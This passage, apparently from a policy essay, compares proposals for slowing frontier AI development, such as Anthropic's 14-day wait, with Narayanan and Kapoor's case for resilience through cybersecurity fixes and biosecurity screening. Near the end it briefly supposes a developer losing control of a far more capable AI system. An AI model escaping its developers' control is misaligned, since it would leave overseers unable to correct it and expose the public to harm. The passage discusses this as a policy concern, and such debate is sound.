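These estimates come from the same family of models that failed to predict METR's November findings, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The main conclusion is more reliable, since a company that keeps doing research will keep making progress. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,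 compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step. Practice with a short wait could make a longer one easier to introduce. Lifland welcomes it for that reason but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Because he forecasts superhuman AI researchers in about a year, he considers a delay of a few months valuable but far too short.

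### What someone who expects gradual change would do

If many companies and countries will have similar AI within months of each other, it makes less sense to rely on controlling a few frontier developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to keep others from getting dangerous AI is brittle. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and Byrnes expects such a discovery.

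They would put more money into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, that means using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and paying experts who report them. Programs that search software for flaws have worked at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained a great deal from these programs, partly because they had better access than attackers to the systems being tested.

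The same approach works for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether the attacker got the information from a frontier model, a free one or a textbook.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help people use AI well. They think a country gains more from digital infrastructure and trained workers than from building the most advanced model a few months early.

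Resilience also has weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, and expect a rough transition in cybersecurity. Their plan also needs many agencies and organisations to work together, which they say the US government does badly. Stronger hospitals and power grids would provide only partial protection if a developer lost control of a system much more capable than the defenders.

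The two sides agree more on policy than on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Lifland endorses Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, though he considers the package too weak. Extra time is also useful to both sides. Four months may be too short to work out how to control superintelligence, but it is long enough to fix a lot of hospital software if someone funds the work.
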